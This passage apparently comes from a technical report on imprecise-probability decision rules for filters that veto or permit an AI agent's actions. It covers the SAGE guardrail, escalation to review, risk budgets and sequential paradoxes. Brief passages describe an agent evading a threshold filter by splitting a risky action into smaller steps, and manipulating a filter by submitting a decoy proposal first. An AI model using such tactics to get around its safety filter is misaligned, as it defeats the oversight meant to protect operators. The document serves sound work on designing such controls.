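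Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how an agent chooses, not a filter, so it has no proposed action, default or caution threshold. With the storm utilities above, an infra-Bayesian agent would choose the backup controller, because 2 exceeds 1.5. A gatekeeper with a limit of 0.0001 would let an AI system run the cautious controller without checking whether another policy was better.

The difference matters most if the agent's utility function is wrong. An agent that gives lost data too small a penalty will underrate the danger, however carefully it treats uncertainty. A filter with its own definition of harm can still veto the agent's action. A designer could turn the infra-Bayesian rule into a filter by giving it two options, the proposed action and the default, and choosing their utilities independently of the agent's. If the default is worth 0, that filter would be the same as the limit on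 the upper probability of harm. Infra-Bayesianism also has its own method of updating on evidence, which affects sequences of decisions.

Unlike a credal set, the structure that Dalrymple cites contains measures whose probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the missing part represents the chance that a process never produces a result. Whenever the set contains a measure, it also contains every smaller one, which leaves upper probabilities unchanged but makes every lower probability 0. This doesn't affect a gatekeeper that checks only an upper limit, but a filter that vetoes outright only when *p*_lo exceeds *C*, as maximality does, could no longer do so. A credal set, which the footnote in the thesis also offers as a candidate, avoids this problem.

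### A guardrail with an explicit set of posteriors

*SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) proposes a guardrail for language models that defines its credal set explicitly. The guardrail chooses among five responses to a request: a normal answer, a limited safe answer, a refusal that points to something safer, internal review, and an incident process that needs separate authorisation. A posterior gives a probability to each of five conditions, from harmless to imminent severe harm. The credal set contains every mixture that puts weight 1 − ε on this posterior and weight ε on an arbitrary distribution. The designer chooses ε to allow for changes in how people use the system.

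The largest expected catastrophic loss over this set has a simple formula. For each response it equals

(1 − ε) × the expected loss under the posterior + ε × the largest possible loss.

This is Ellsberg's rule with ρ = 1 − ε and complete ignorance as the surrounding set. The filter keeps every response for which the result does not exceed a ceiling κ. It then chooses among these by the worst-case value of a secondary loss, which covers unnecessary refusals, privacy, review work and delay. Suppose ε and κ are both 0.01:

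| Response | Expected loss under the posterior | Largest possible loss | Worst-case expected loss | Within the ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 0.002 | 1 | 0.012 | no |
| Limited safe answer | 0.0004 | 0.2 | 0.0024 | yes |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |

The normal answer's expected loss under the posterior is a fifth of the ceiling, yet the filter excludes it. With ε = 0.005, its worst-case expected loss would be 0.007 and it would pass. The choice of ε therefore matters as much as the evidence about the request. If ε is larger than κ, the filter rejects every response whose largest possible loss is 1, even if the posterior probability of harm is zero.

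SAGE and Safeguarded AI both exclude options by a worst case. To choose among the rest, SAGE applies a worst case again, while the gatekeeper would use typical performance. SAGE also specifies what to do if no response meets the ceiling, which a fixed limit alone does not. The filter then picks the permitted response with the smallest worst-case loss and leaves the ceiling unchanged.

The rule for escalating to review seems less well designed. The filter sends a request to review if a separate measure of uncertainty is high, or if the two smallest worst-case losses among the permitted responses differ by less than a set amount. A refusal and an internal review would often both have a worst-case loss near zero. Taken literally, the rule would then send even harmless requests to review unless the designer set that amount to zero. The filter could instead escalate when the interval for the normal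 answer contains the ceiling, as E-admissibility and maximality would suggest.

The evidence for SAGE is mainly mathematical proofs about its rule, such as a proof that increasing ε can only shrink the set of acceptable responses. Eslamimehr also sent 84 test cases to each of ten commercial models and obtained 794 responses, but automated judges successfully scored only 375 of them. Estimates of harmful compliance were low, based on one response per prompt and no human judges. The experiment compares the models' own behaviour, so it does not show how often SAGE's choice rule would stop a harmful answer or block a harmless one.

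## How often each rule leaves an action undecided

SAGE's review rule could send even harmless requests to a person, so a designer needs to know how often a rule leaves an action undecided. If the default has a constant value, E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance all leave the action undecided when *p*_lo ≤ *C* ≤ *p*_hi, whereas Γ-maximin vetoes it.

The rate therefore depends on how wide the intervals are and how many proposals lie near *C*. Suppose every interval spans a factor of 15, as the patch's does, and proposals are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in a million to certainty, a range of six powers of ten. About log₁₀(15)/6, or 20%, of the intervals then contain *C*. If better evidence narrowed every interval to a factor of 4, the share would fall to 10%. Most proposals from a real agent may be far safer than this even spread assumes, in which case the rate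 would be much lower.

### When part of the belief is left open

A credal set like SAGE's lets a share ε of belief go to any distribution. If the central estimate of the harm probability is *p*, the interval runs from (1 − ε)*p* to (1 − ε)*p* + ε. Its upper end is at least ε even when *p* is zero, so a filter with ε ≥ *C* never clears an action. It vetoes outright only when (1 − ε)*p* exceeds *C*. If ε = 0.02 and *C* = 0.01, every action with a central probability up to about 0.0102 is undecided.

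If ε is smaller than *C*, the filter permits actions with *p* below (*C* − ε)/(1 − ε). The table uses *C* = 0.01 and the same even spread of proposals as before.

| ε | Permits when *p* is below | Vetoes when *p* is above | Undecided share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0090 | 0.0100 | 0.8% |
| 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.0101 | 5% |
| 0.009 | 0.0010 | 0.0101 | 17% |
| 0.02 | never | 0.0102 | 67% |

For the critical server, *C* is about one in a million, so ε would also have to be below one in a million. Few designers could honestly claim that much confidence in a model of what an AI system might do.

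The result is this severe because the upper bound assigns all of ε to harm. A designer who can defend a limit on how often unmodelled situations end in data loss, say one time in twenty, can replace ε with 0.05ε in the upper bound. With ε = 0.02, the upper bound is then 0.001 at *p* = 0, and the filter permits actions with *p* below about 0.0092. The one-in-twenty limit is a further judgement, but one that people can debate, unlike a blanket reserve for the unknown.

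### Counting harmless trials

A share of open belief can also shrink as evidence comes in. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) describes the imprecise Dirichlet model, which starts from a set of priors and applies Bayesian updating to each one. With only two outcomes, harm and no harm, it becomes an imprecise version of the beta model used earlier. Troffaes, in *Decision making under severe uncertainty & applications in classification and risk analysis*, sets its bounds beside the single-prior estimate. After *n* harms in *N* trials, they are

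*p*_lo = *n* / (*N* + *s*) and *p*_hi = (*n* + *s*) / (*N* + *s*),

where *s* is the weight of the prior, measured in trials. Jansen and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to leaving a share of belief open around the observed frequency. The share is *s*/(*N* + *s*), so with *s* = 2 it falls to 0.02 after 98 trials.

When no harm has occurred, the interval runs from 0 to *s*/(*N* + *s*). With *s* = 2 and *C* = 0.01, the set-valued filter clears the action after 199 harmless trials, compared with 99 for a filter that uses the Beta(1, 1) prior. With *C* = 0.000001, they need 1,999,999 and 999,999 trials. Before clearing the action, the single-prior filter vetoes it, while the set-valued filter is undecided because a lower probability of zero can never justify a veto.

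Harms that do occur shift the undecided stretch without changing its length:

| Harms observed | Veto | Undecided | Permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | up to 198 trials | from 199 |
| 1 | up to 97 trials | 98 to 298 | from 299 |
| 10 | up to 997 trials | 998 to 1,198 | from 1,199 |

The undecided stretch is about *s*/*C* trials long, here 200, regardless of the number of harms. If an action's true harm probability *q* is below *C* and harms arrive at their long-run rate, the filter permits the action after roughly *s*(1 − *C*)/(*C* − *q*) trials, which is about 250 when *q* is 0.002 and 1,980 when *q* is 0.009. The longer wait matters little for each installation, because at 0.009 the patch is worth only 0.1 more than the default.

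Another way to build the set is to keep every harm probability whose likelihood is at least α times that of the best-fitting one. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) uses this method. After *N* harmless trials, the upper probability is 1 − α^(1/*N*). With α = 0.05, a filter with *C* = 0.01 clears the action after 299 trials. With α = 0.95, the value used in the paper's tests on unfamiliar images, it clears the action after six. Six harmless trials are very weak evidence that a harm probability is below one in a hundred, so a low rate of indecision can mean that the set is too narrow.

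### Choices among several options

The three set-valued rules can give different rates when there are more than two options. In an example from Troffaes, a company can buy new machinery, use overtime or do nothing. The profit, in thousands of pounds, is 440 with the machinery if demand rises and 260 if it does not. Overtime gives 420 or 300, and doing nothing gives 370 either way. Market research then narrows the probability of higher demand from between 0.5 and 0.8 to between 0.6 and 0.65. Working out the expected profits gives these results:

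| Probability of higher demand | Machinery | Overtime | Nothing | Γ-maximin | E-admissibility and maximality | Interval dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 350–404 | 360–396 | 370 | nothing | all three | all three |
| 0.6 to 0.65 | 368–377 | 372–378 | 370 | overtime | overtime | overtime, machinery |

After the research, E-admissibility and maximality both select only overtime, because it now has the highest expected profit at every probability in the range. Interval dominance still does not rule out the machinery, because the two profit ranges overlap. By the inclusion theorem, interval dominance can never be more decisive than either of the other rules.

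Jansen and colleagues compare ten stocks under five economic scenarios, with a lower and an upper bound on each scenario's probability. Γ-maximin selects one stock, E-admissibility keeps two others, and maximality keeps all three. Interval dominance also keeps these three, based on ranges calculated from the paper's payoffs.

Jansen and colleagues propose two measures of how strongly the credal set supports each surviving option, which a count of the options does not show. Both describe the region of the credal set where the option has the highest expected utility. The maximal extent, which an earlier section applied to the patch, is the greatest distance across that region. The uniform extent is the size of the largest evenly shaped block of distributions that fits inside it, and it is needed because a region can be long and very thin. The two E-admissible stocks have maximal extents of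 about 0.15 and 0.2, but both have a uniform extent of 0.025, so the second stock's apparent advantage lies in a single direction.

For one action and one default with a constant value, the uniform extent is always half the maximal extent, so it adds no information. But the extents indicate how much more evidence a decision needs. For the patch, the default's extent is 0.02, so *p*_hi has to fall by two thirds before the filter can permit it. If the interval ran from 0.002 to 0.0105, the default's extent would be 0.0005, and a little more evidence of safety could be enough for the filter to permit the patch.

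Rates of indecision estimated from random decision problems depend on how the problems are generated. Nakharutai and colleagues draw payoffs at random and then subtract a constant from each new option's payoffs. They prove that the size of the constant determines whether the new option is maximal, survives only interval dominance, or survives neither rule, and they use this to set the number of survivors in the benchmark described earlier. In some of their problems with 256 options, maximality keeps one option while interval dominance keeps all 256. In others, both rules keep all 256. The benchmark therefore does not measure how often indecision occurs in practice.

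### Evidence from classification

The best measurements of indecision come from credal classifiers, which assign cases to classes using a set of probability distributions. When different distributions make different classes most probable, the classifier returns several classes. Its determinacy is the share of cases for which it returns a single class.

*Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (Corani and Antonucci, 2012) tests two such classifiers on 40 data sets, with ten runs of five-fold cross-validation on each. Both classifiers average the predictions of several models and use maximality to choose classes. The prior weight of each model can vary over a wide range but can't fall below 0.01, which avoids belief inertia. One classifier uses ordinary Bayesian weights, and the other uses the logarithms of the models' posterior probabilities to make the weights more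 even.

*Epistemic irrelevance in credal nets* (2010) reports a similar comparison for a model that recognises characters in sequence. The model gave a single answer in 7,369 of 7,743 cases.

| Classifier | Single answers | Single-prior accuracy where the credal classifier is decided | Single-prior accuracy where it is undecided | Sets containing the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corani and Antonucci, Bayesian weights | 94% | 83% | 52% | 90%, with 2.3 classes on average |
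| Corani and Antonucci, smoothed weights | 99% | 82% | 47% | 95%, with 2 classes on average |
| *Epistemic irrelevance in credal nets* | 95% | not reported here | 65% | 94%, with about 3 characters |

The single-prior classifier does much worse on the cases that the credal classifier leaves undecided, so this indecision is a useful warning, and it is also rare. The 94% and 99% figures come from the same data sets and differ because the smoothed weights change less when the prior changes. Larger data sets tended to produce fewer undecided cases with the Bayesian weights.

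Widening the credal set can make the remaining decisions safer. *Tractable Inference in Credal Sentential Decision Diagrams* (2020) reports a test in which accuracy on decided cases stayed close to one even when the sets were wide, and only the share of decided cases fell.

An action filter's rates could be very different for several reasons. These classifiers treat all errors as equally bad, so with two classes their decision depends only on whether a probability is above or below one half. The patch's interval, from 0.002 to 0.03, lies entirely below one half and would settle that decision. A filter with *C* = 0.01 needs far more precise estimates, and an agent may also propose actions unlike anything in its records. The last column of the table has no useful counterpart for a filter, because a set containing both "permit" and "veto" always contains the right verdict.

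Scoring a system also requires choosing how much credit to give an undecided answer, since a system that never decides makes no errors. Corani and Antonucci give the example of two doctors diagnosing patients as healthy or ill. One guesses at random and the other always answers "healthy or ill". A score that gives half a point for a two-class answer rates them equally on average, but a risk-averse hospital would prefer the doctor who admits ignorance, because that doctor's score varies less. Corani and Antonucci therefore give a correct two-class answer between 0.65 and 0.8 of the credit for a correct single answer. At 0.65, the sets from the classifier with smoothed weights score about 0.95 × 0.65 = 0.62 per undecided case, compared with 0.47 for the single-prior answer. They call the comparison an open problem when some errors are worse than others, as they are for an action filter.

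*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to produce credal sets with neural networks without the usual need to train many of them, which makes the method feasible for some large existing models. The tests measure properties of the sets, such as how often a set covers the truth and how small it is.

Löhr and colleagues, who also test decisions, use a method that widens the set when few training examples resemble the new case. As microscope images of blood cells were increasingly corrupted, accuracy fell and their sets grew, while the sets from earlier methods barely changed. A set-valued filter built this way would presumably be undecided more often in unfamiliar situations, which is when a designer would want a person to help.

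The decision rule applies Γ-maximin to the largest losses. In a simulated driving task, an agent plans a route from a fixed data set. A short cut through three hazardous cells has the better average result but leads to a crash on about 27% of drives. An agent that maximised average reward always took the short cut. An agent that guarded against large losses but relied on the observed crash frequency also took it when the data contained no crash. The agent that used Γ-maximin with a credal set never took it. This is good evidence for treating missing data as a danger, but the rule always selects one route, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a rule leaves an action undecided.

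None of these studies measures how often a set-valued rule is undecided when it filters an AI agent's actions. The bandit experiment comes closest. Its guardrail rejected almost every arm at small α, but it had no undecided verdict.

### What an undecided case costs

The simplest response to an undecided case is to veto the action, as under Γ-maximin. Vetoing the patch gives up at most 0.8 in expected utility, but a similar loss recurs whenever the filter cannot clear a harmless action.

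Collecting more data on live servers can cause large losses. If the patch's harm probability is 0.002, 199 installations have a 33% chance of causing at least one data loss. If it is 0.03, the first data loss comes after about 33 installations on average, and the expected total loss by then is 67 units. The filter would then usually veto further installations, because one data loss in fewer than 98 installations is enough for a veto.

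Testing the steps that lead to harm separately can reduce the number of live installations needed. Suppose one of 100 live installations clashed with the backup routine, and 10 of 50 deliberate clashes on a test server destroyed data. With *s* = 2, the clash probability is between 1/102 and 3/102, and the probability that a clash destroys data is between 10/52 and 12/52. Multiplying the two lower bounds and the two upper bounds, as Troffaes does for a credal classifier, gives an interval from 0.0019 to 0.0068 for the probability that an installation destroys data through a clash. If clashes are the only way the patch can destroy data, the filter can permit it after 100 live installations instead of 199.

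A person can settle the case faster if they have information the filter lacks, such as how the backup routine works. If nobody has that information, the reviewer faces the same interval, and review only transfers the decision. A filter should also weigh the time and attention that review takes against the benefit of asking.

### Escalation with a price

A filter with a single harm probability *p* can refer actions to a reviewer using the two cut-offs described earlier. If the reviewer is always right and each review lowers utility by *c*, the filter refers an action when *p* is between *c*/*L* and 1 − *c*/*b*. With *b* = 1, *L* = 99 and *c* = 0.1, that is between about 0.001 and 0.9.

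The filter would ask these questions even if *p* were known exactly, so they have nothing to do with imprecision. It escalates about 49% of the evenly spread proposals used above. A set-valued filter that asks only when it is undecided escalates about 20%, if its intervals span a factor of 15. To bring the single-probability filter down to a similar rate, the designer would have to raise *c* to about 0.87, nearly the whole benefit of the patch.

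The two approaches also refer different actions for review. In the table, *C* is always 0.01 and review costs 0.1. The last column shows which options remain under E-admissibility or maximality when review is one of the options.

| Benefit and loss | Harm interval | Verdict if only undecided cases go to review | Options left when review has a price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 99 | 0.0001 to 0.0005 | permit | permit |
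| 1 and 99 | 0.004 to 0.009 | permit | review |
| 1 and 99 (the patch) | 0.002 to 0.03 | review | review |
| 1 and 99 | 0.012 to 0.05 | veto | review |
| 0.05 and 4.95 | 0.002 to 0.03 | review | permit, veto |

Once review is an option with its own utility, the filter is no longer undecided about the patch. The patch's whole interval lies between 0.001 and 0.9, so asking is the best option under every distribution in the credal set. In the last row, the interval is just as wide, but the stakes are too small to justify a review. The filter remains undecided between permitting and vetoing, and the designer needs a fallback such as Γ-maximin. Where a review is justified, imprecision matters only when the interval contains one of the two new cut-offs. For an action with a benefit of 1 and a loss of 99, an interval from 0.0005 to 0.002 would leave the filter undecided between permitting and asking.

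The upper cut-off depends heavily on how often the reviewer misses harmful actions. If the reviewer misses one in ten, escalating is worth 0.9 − 10.9*p*, and a veto becomes better once *p* exceeds about 0.083 instead of 0.9. The lower cut-off rises only from 0.0010 to 0.0011. A designer who does not know the miss rate has another imprecise probability to deal with, and longer queues could raise both that rate and the cost of each review.

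## What goes wrong when a filter decides many times in sequence

A filter can judge each proposal sensibly and still handle a long series of them badly. An agent working for a week may submit thousands of actions, and the verdict on one can change what the others achieve. When the filter uses a single probability, the main danger is that the small risks it permits add up. A filter with a credal set can also refuse each of two actions that together would guarantee a gain, or end up worse off because it looked at free evidence.

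### Small risks that accumulate

Suppose a filter with *C* = 0.01 permits 100 actions, each with a harm probability just under 0.01. If the harms are independent, the probability of at least one harm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. For 100 installations of the patch, each with the committee's average harm probability of 0.006, it is about 0.45.

These figures alone do not show that the threshold is wrong. If the utilities of the installations add up, 100 patches bring an average benefit of 99.4 units and an average loss of 59.4, so the company gains 40 on average. The threshold fails when losses are worse than additive. For example, a data loss might end the whole project, so that the company also forgoes every later patch. If 100 more installations are planned, they are worth about 30 units, allowing for the chance that the project ends early. The next failure would then lose 129 units instead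 of 99, and the correct threshold would fall from 0.01 to 1/130, or about 0.0077.

Treating the installations as independent is also an assumption, and it fails if the committee is unsure which theory is true, because the same theory governs all 100. The probability of at least one data loss is 0.18 if each installation has a harm probability of 0.002, and 0.95 if each has 0.03. Weighting these two probabilities by the committee's votes gives 0.29, below the 0.45 that independence implies. A filter that does not weight the theories can only report the interval from 0.18 to 0.95.

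An agent can also get around a fixed threshold by splitting an action into parts. A filter with *C* = 0.01 vetoes a migration with a harm probability of 0.03, but it permits four steps with a probability of 0.0075 each. An expected-utility rule prevents this if the benefit is also divided among the steps. A step with a benefit of 0.25 and a loss of 99 has a threshold of about 0.0025, so the filter vetoes it. If the whole benefit arrives with the last step, the earlier steps have no benefit, so the filter has to evaluate the complete task.

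One remedy is a risk budget for the whole sequence. The probability that at least one of several harms occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, however the harms are related. A filter can therefore add up the harm probabilities of the actions it permits and stop before the total exceeds, say, 0.05. A filter with a credal set can add up the upper probabilities, and the bound still holds. A budget of 0.05 allows eight installations of the patch at 0.006 each, but only one at 0.03. The system-wide limit in the 2026 proposal by Bengio and colleagues has a similar purpose.

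If the filter spends the budget first come, first served, routine patches can use it up just before an urgent one arrives. A designer can instead raise *L* for every action until the expected total fits the budget. With *L* = 199, the threshold for a patch with a benefit of 1 falls to 0.005, so the filter vetoes routine patches with a harm probability of 0.006. An urgent patch with the same harm probability and a benefit of 20 still passes. Either way, the designer has to decide what the filter does once the budget is gone, since refusal is not always safe.

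### Two refusals that forgo a certain gain

The opposite error is to refuse actions that would be safe together. The best-known example is from Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), adapted here to a power grid. Suppose the probability *s* that demand surges tomorrow lies between 0.1 and 0.8. The controller first proposes to sell reserve power, which loses 10 if demand surges and gains 15 if it does not. It then proposes to buy emergency power, which gains 15 if demand surges and loses 10 if it does not. No new evidence arrives between the two proposals.

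| Verdicts | Surge | No surge | Lower expected utility | Upper expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Permit only the sale | −10 | 15 | −5 | 12.5 |
| Permit only the purchase | 15 | −10 | −7.5 | 10 |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A filter that uses Γ-maximin and compares each proposal with doing nothing refuses both, because each has a negative lower expected utility. E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance allow either choice on each proposal, so a filter using one of those rules may also refuse both. But permitting both yields 5 units whether or not demand surges.

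A filter with a single probability never rejects both bets. It permits the sale if *s* is below 0.6 and the purchase if *s* is above 0.4, and every number meets at least one of these conditions. Elga concludes that perfect rationality requires precise probabilities. His premise is that it is irrational to reject both bets when the agent knows in advance that both are coming, cares only about money and will not change its opinion. He allows that the agent may accept just one, since someone confident of a surge may reasonably prefer the purchase alone. He admits that he has no further argument for the premise and asks readers to picture the case.

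Each of the four rules satisfies the premise if the filter applies it once to the four rows of the table. Permitting both is better than refusing both under every distribution, and the margin is wide enough that even interval dominance eliminates refusing both. Γ-maximin permits both. The other three rules eliminate only refusing both, because permitting the sale alone is best when *s* is below 0.4 and permitting the purchase alone is best when *s* is above 0.6.

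The rules differ when the filter decides in sequence but knows which choices are coming. A Γ-maximin filter can predict that it will permit the purchase if it permits the sale, since the pair guarantees 5 and the sale alone could be worth −5. If it refuses the sale, it will also refuse the purchase, leaving it with 0. It therefore permits both and gains 5. Elga lists Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule among those that allow an agent to refuse both bets, but this is true only if the agent evaluates each bet separately.

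E-admissibility and maximality are more vulnerable to this problem. A filter that looks ahead can refuse the sale, because refusing the sale and permitting the purchase is an acceptable plan. When the purchase arrives, the filter compares it with doing nothing, and the rule allows it to refuse again. Both rules allow each refusal, but refusing both is the only sequence they exclude at the start. Levi accepts this consequence. Elga reports that Levi denies that an agent must use the same distribution in both choices and thinks this requirement would make judgements of probability too rigid over time.

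### Elga's case against the repairs

Elga considers several rules that would avoid the double refusal. One is to act on the midpoint of the interval, which here is 0.45. He objects that this defeats the purpose of having an interval. In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. If the evidence does not determine a precise probability that the next object is toothpaste, it would be strange if the same evidence determined that a ticket that pays $100 if it is toothpaste is worth exactly $45.

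Another proposal is that an agent's choices narrow its probability interval. After refusing the sale, the filter would discard every probability at which the sale was a good idea, leaving 0.6 to 0.8, and would then permit the purchase. Elga replies that an agent's choice is not evidence about whatever the bets concern. For a filter this is also a practical problem, because an auditor would find a logged surge probability of at least 0.6 with no basis except the filter's own veto.

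A filter could instead keep its interval but follow a plan, so that refusing the sale commits it to permitting the purchase. Elga's counterexample is Sally, who cares only about money. If she has already refused one bet, accepting or refusing the other has the same monetary results as if she had never been offered the first. He argues that rationality therefore cannot require her to choose differently in the two cases. The same reasoning counts against a rule that permits each refusal separately but condemns refusing both, because such a rule makes the verdict on the purchase depend on a bet that no longer affects the outcome.

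The argument about Sally is weaker for a filter, because a designer writes its program before any proposal arrives. The designer can therefore compare programs, and one that never refuses both the sale and the purchase is better than one that sometimes does. But an agent could manipulate a filter that follows such a program. If the agent wanted only the purchase, it could submit the sale first and wait for the filter to refuse it. The filter would then have to permit the purchase, whose lower expected utility is −7.5.

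In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler also considers Elga's argument inadequate. For an action filter, the most questionable assumption is that the agent knows in advance what it will be offered. A filter that refuses the sale without knowing that the purchase will follow has not knowingly given up a certain gain.

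Such a filter can still recover the gain if the sale remains available. It could keep vetoed proposals on a list and evaluate each new proposal together with them. When the purchase arrives, the filter would calculate that the pair is worth 5 and permit both. The number of combinations doubles with each proposal added to the list, so with ten vetoed proposals the filter would have to check 1,024 combinations for each new one. In practice the designer would have to restrict the search to proposals that depend on the same uncertain event.

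### A test that is alarming whatever the result

A credal set can also cause trouble when new evidence arrives. Suppose a patch has a harm probability of exactly 0.006, so installing it has an expected utility of 0.4. A new diagnostic tool then reports red or green for the patch, each with probability 0.5, but nobody has studied how the results relate to data loss.

Let *x* be the probability that the tool reports red and the patch does harm. Since harm has probability 0.006 in total, *x* can be anything from 0 to 0.006. The probability of harm is *x* / 0.5 given a red result and (0.006 − *x*) / 0.5 given a green result, so each lies between 0 and 0.012.

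The harm probability is 0.006 before the test and anywhere from 0 to 0.012 after it, whatever the result. This widening is called dilation. A Γ-maximin filter with *C* = 0.01 permits the patch before the test and vetoes it after either result, because the upper probability, 0.012, is above the threshold. Under E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance, the patch goes from permitted to undecided.

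The filter therefore does better without the test, because it then permits the patch and gains 0.4 on average, whereas after the test it vetoes the patch and gains nothing. A filter that foresees this and follows Γ-maximin would give up as much as 0.4 units to avoid a free test.

Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos (2005), in *Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees*, adapt a similar example from Teddy Seidenfeld's 2004 work. An event has a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and someone tosses a fair coin. One bet pays 1 if the coin lands heads and the event occurs, or if the coin lands tails and the event does not occur. Before the toss, the probability of winning is exactly one half, whatever the probability of the event. After the toss, the probability of winning is between 0.25 and 0.75, whichever way the coin landed.

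The agent can pay 0.4 to take this bet before the toss, for a net expected value of 0.1. Or it can pay 0.35 to see the coin first and then choose between a certain 0.4 and a bet for or against the event. After the toss, an agent using Γ-maximin takes the certain 0.4, because either bet could be worth as little as 0.25, so its net value is 0.05. An agent that looks ahead therefore pays 0.05 more to bet without seeing the coin. If it saw the coin and then bet on the event after heads and against it after tails, its net expected value would be 0.15.

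Kikuti and his co-authors calculate a variation in which the coin's probability of heads is known only to lie between 0.4 and 0.5. Betting before the toss then has the same lower value as waiting, 0.05, so the agent no longer has a reason to avoid the coin. The effect is therefore strongest when the agent knows a combined probability precisely but knows little about its parts.

### Why a single probability never makes free evidence harmful

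The British statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent with a single probability distribution, who maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes's theorem, never expects to lose by looking at free evidence. Let *t* stand for the possible results of a test and *a* for the available actions. Good's theorem follows from the inequality

Σ_*t* *P*(*t*) max_*a* E[*u*(*a*) | *t*] ≥ max_*a* Σ_*t* *P*(*t*) E[*u*(*a*) | *t*].

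The left side is the expected utility of choosing after seeing the result, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing without seeing it. Choosing the best action for each result cannot be worse, because the agent can always take the action it would have chosen without seeing the result, whatever the result is.

Every distribution in the credal set for the diagnostic tool obeys this theorem. If *x* is 0.003, the tool is uninformative, and the filter gains 0.4 with or without it. If *x* is 0, all the harm falls among the green results, so the filter would install the patch only after red and gain 0.5 on average. Under each distribution, running the tool is therefore worth between 0 and 0.1. A Γ-maximin filter nevertheless loses 0.4 by running it, because it uses a different distribution after each result, namely the one in which all the harm falls among results of that color.

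An adversary could exploit this to get a useful action vetoed. Publishing a report whose relevance nobody can assess might widen the interval past *C*. When the default is worth 0, the adversary cannot use the same method to guarantee that a vetoed action gets permitted. The original harm probability is an average of the probabilities after each result, so at least one result must leave the upper probability at least as high as before, and a Γ-maximin veto will remain in place after that result.

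Partial knowledge of how the test works reduces the loss but does not remove it. Suppose the designer knows that a red result is never more reassuring than a green one. The harm probability is then at most 0.006 after green and between 0.006 and 0.012 after red, so the filter installs the patch after green and vetoes it after red. The lower expected utility of this policy is 0.2, still less than the 0.4 from installing without the test, because the tool may be uninformative.

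Bounding the strength of the test works better. If the designer can show that neither result raises the harm probability by more than half, the upper probability after the test is 0.009, and the filter still permits the patch. Data losses are too rare to show this directly, but the designer could again use clashes with the backup routine as a proxy.

### Solving the last choice first

The grid example and the diagnostic tool both raise the question of whether a filter can solve a sequence of decisions one step at a time. The standard method is dynamic programming, also called backward induction. It solves the last choice first, discards the losing options, and works backwards to the beginning. It relies on what the mathematician Richard Bellman called the principle of optimality. For example, if the best route from one town to another passes through a third, the part after the third town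 must be the best route from there to the destination.

De Cooman and Troffaes (2005), in *Dynamic Programming for Deterministic Discrete-Time Systems with Uncertain Gain*, ask which rules for credal sets satisfy this principle. In their model, a controller knows exactly how its actions move a system from one state to the next but does not know the gains, which add up along the way. They find that Bellman's method works for maximality and what they call robust optimality, but not for Γ-maximin. Robust optimality keeps a path if it is best under at least one distribution in the credal set, so it matches E-admissibility. They criticise earlier work that extended Bellman's method to imprecise probabilities without checking that it finds optimal paths.

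Maximality works because it compares options by the difference between them. If two continuations follow the same first step, the gain from that step cancels out. If one continuation is worse than the other under every distribution, the filter can therefore discard it without considering the earlier steps. De Cooman and Troffaes also prove that, under a technical condition that any finite list of options meets, every path that maximality discards is worse than some path that it keeps. Discarding a path early therefore never removes the only reason to reject another.

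Under Γ-maximin, the gain from an earlier step can change which later option is best. In the grid example, if the filter has refused the sale, doing nothing is better than the purchase (0 against −7.5). If the filter has permitted the sale, adding the purchase raises the lower expected utility from −5 to 5. A filter that evaluated the purchase in isolation would reject it and miss the best plan, which includes both trades.

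Interval dominance fails for another reason. Consider again the proposal to bring reserve generators online, worth −10 in a surge and 2 otherwise, with a surge probability between 0.1 and 0.6. Suppose the controller does this and must then choose between a flexible contract, which gains 1 in a surge and nothing otherwise, and a fixed one, which gains 0.7 either way. If the filter considers only this second choice, interval dominance discards the flexible contract, because its upper expected utility of 0.6 is below the fixed contract's 0.7. If the filter includes the result of the first step, expected utility ranges from −4.6 to 0.9 with the flexible contract and from −4.5 to 1.5 with the fixed one. These ranges overlap, so interval dominance applied to the whole sequence keeps both.

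Dynamic programming thus gives a different answer from the rule itself, and a better one here, because the fixed contract is worth at least 0.1 more under every distribution. Interval dominance can still be used for a first round of elimination at each stage, as it is for a single choice, provided the final comparison of whole sequences uses maximality.

Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*, study a stricter requirement, which they call subtree perfectness. The solution for the remaining part of a problem must be the same whether the agent considers that part alone or within the larger problem. In their example, someone who plans to refuse scones now and choose ice cream over cake later should also choose ice cream when offered only those two.

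They prove that a rule meets this requirement only if it ranks all options, with ties allowed, and satisfies two further conditions, one of which resembles Savage's sure-thing principle. Dynamic programming needs less, and guarantees only that every optimal plan continues in a way that is optimal locally. Other continuations may look equally acceptable once the agent gets there. In the grid example, every optimal plan permits the purchase after refusing the sale, but once the sale has been refused, E-admissibility and maximality also accept refusing the purchase.

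The comparison below combines the two sets of results with the examples. It assumes that every observation the filter might make has a lower probability above zero.

| Rule | Ranks all options | Dynamic programming finds the rule's own best plans | Subtree perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with one probability | yes | yes | yes |
| Γ-maximin | yes | no | no |
| E-admissibility | no | yes | no |
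| Maximality | no | yes | no |
| Interval dominance | no | no | no |

Even when dynamic programming works, it may discard few plans. In Seidenfeld's example, the agent has three options after each result of the toss. Γ-maximin keeps one, E-admissibility keeps the two bets, and maximality and interval dominance keep all three. Since the agent needs a choice for heads and another for tails, this leaves one, four or nine plans to compare at the start. The numbers multiply with each further observation.

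### Committing to a whole plan

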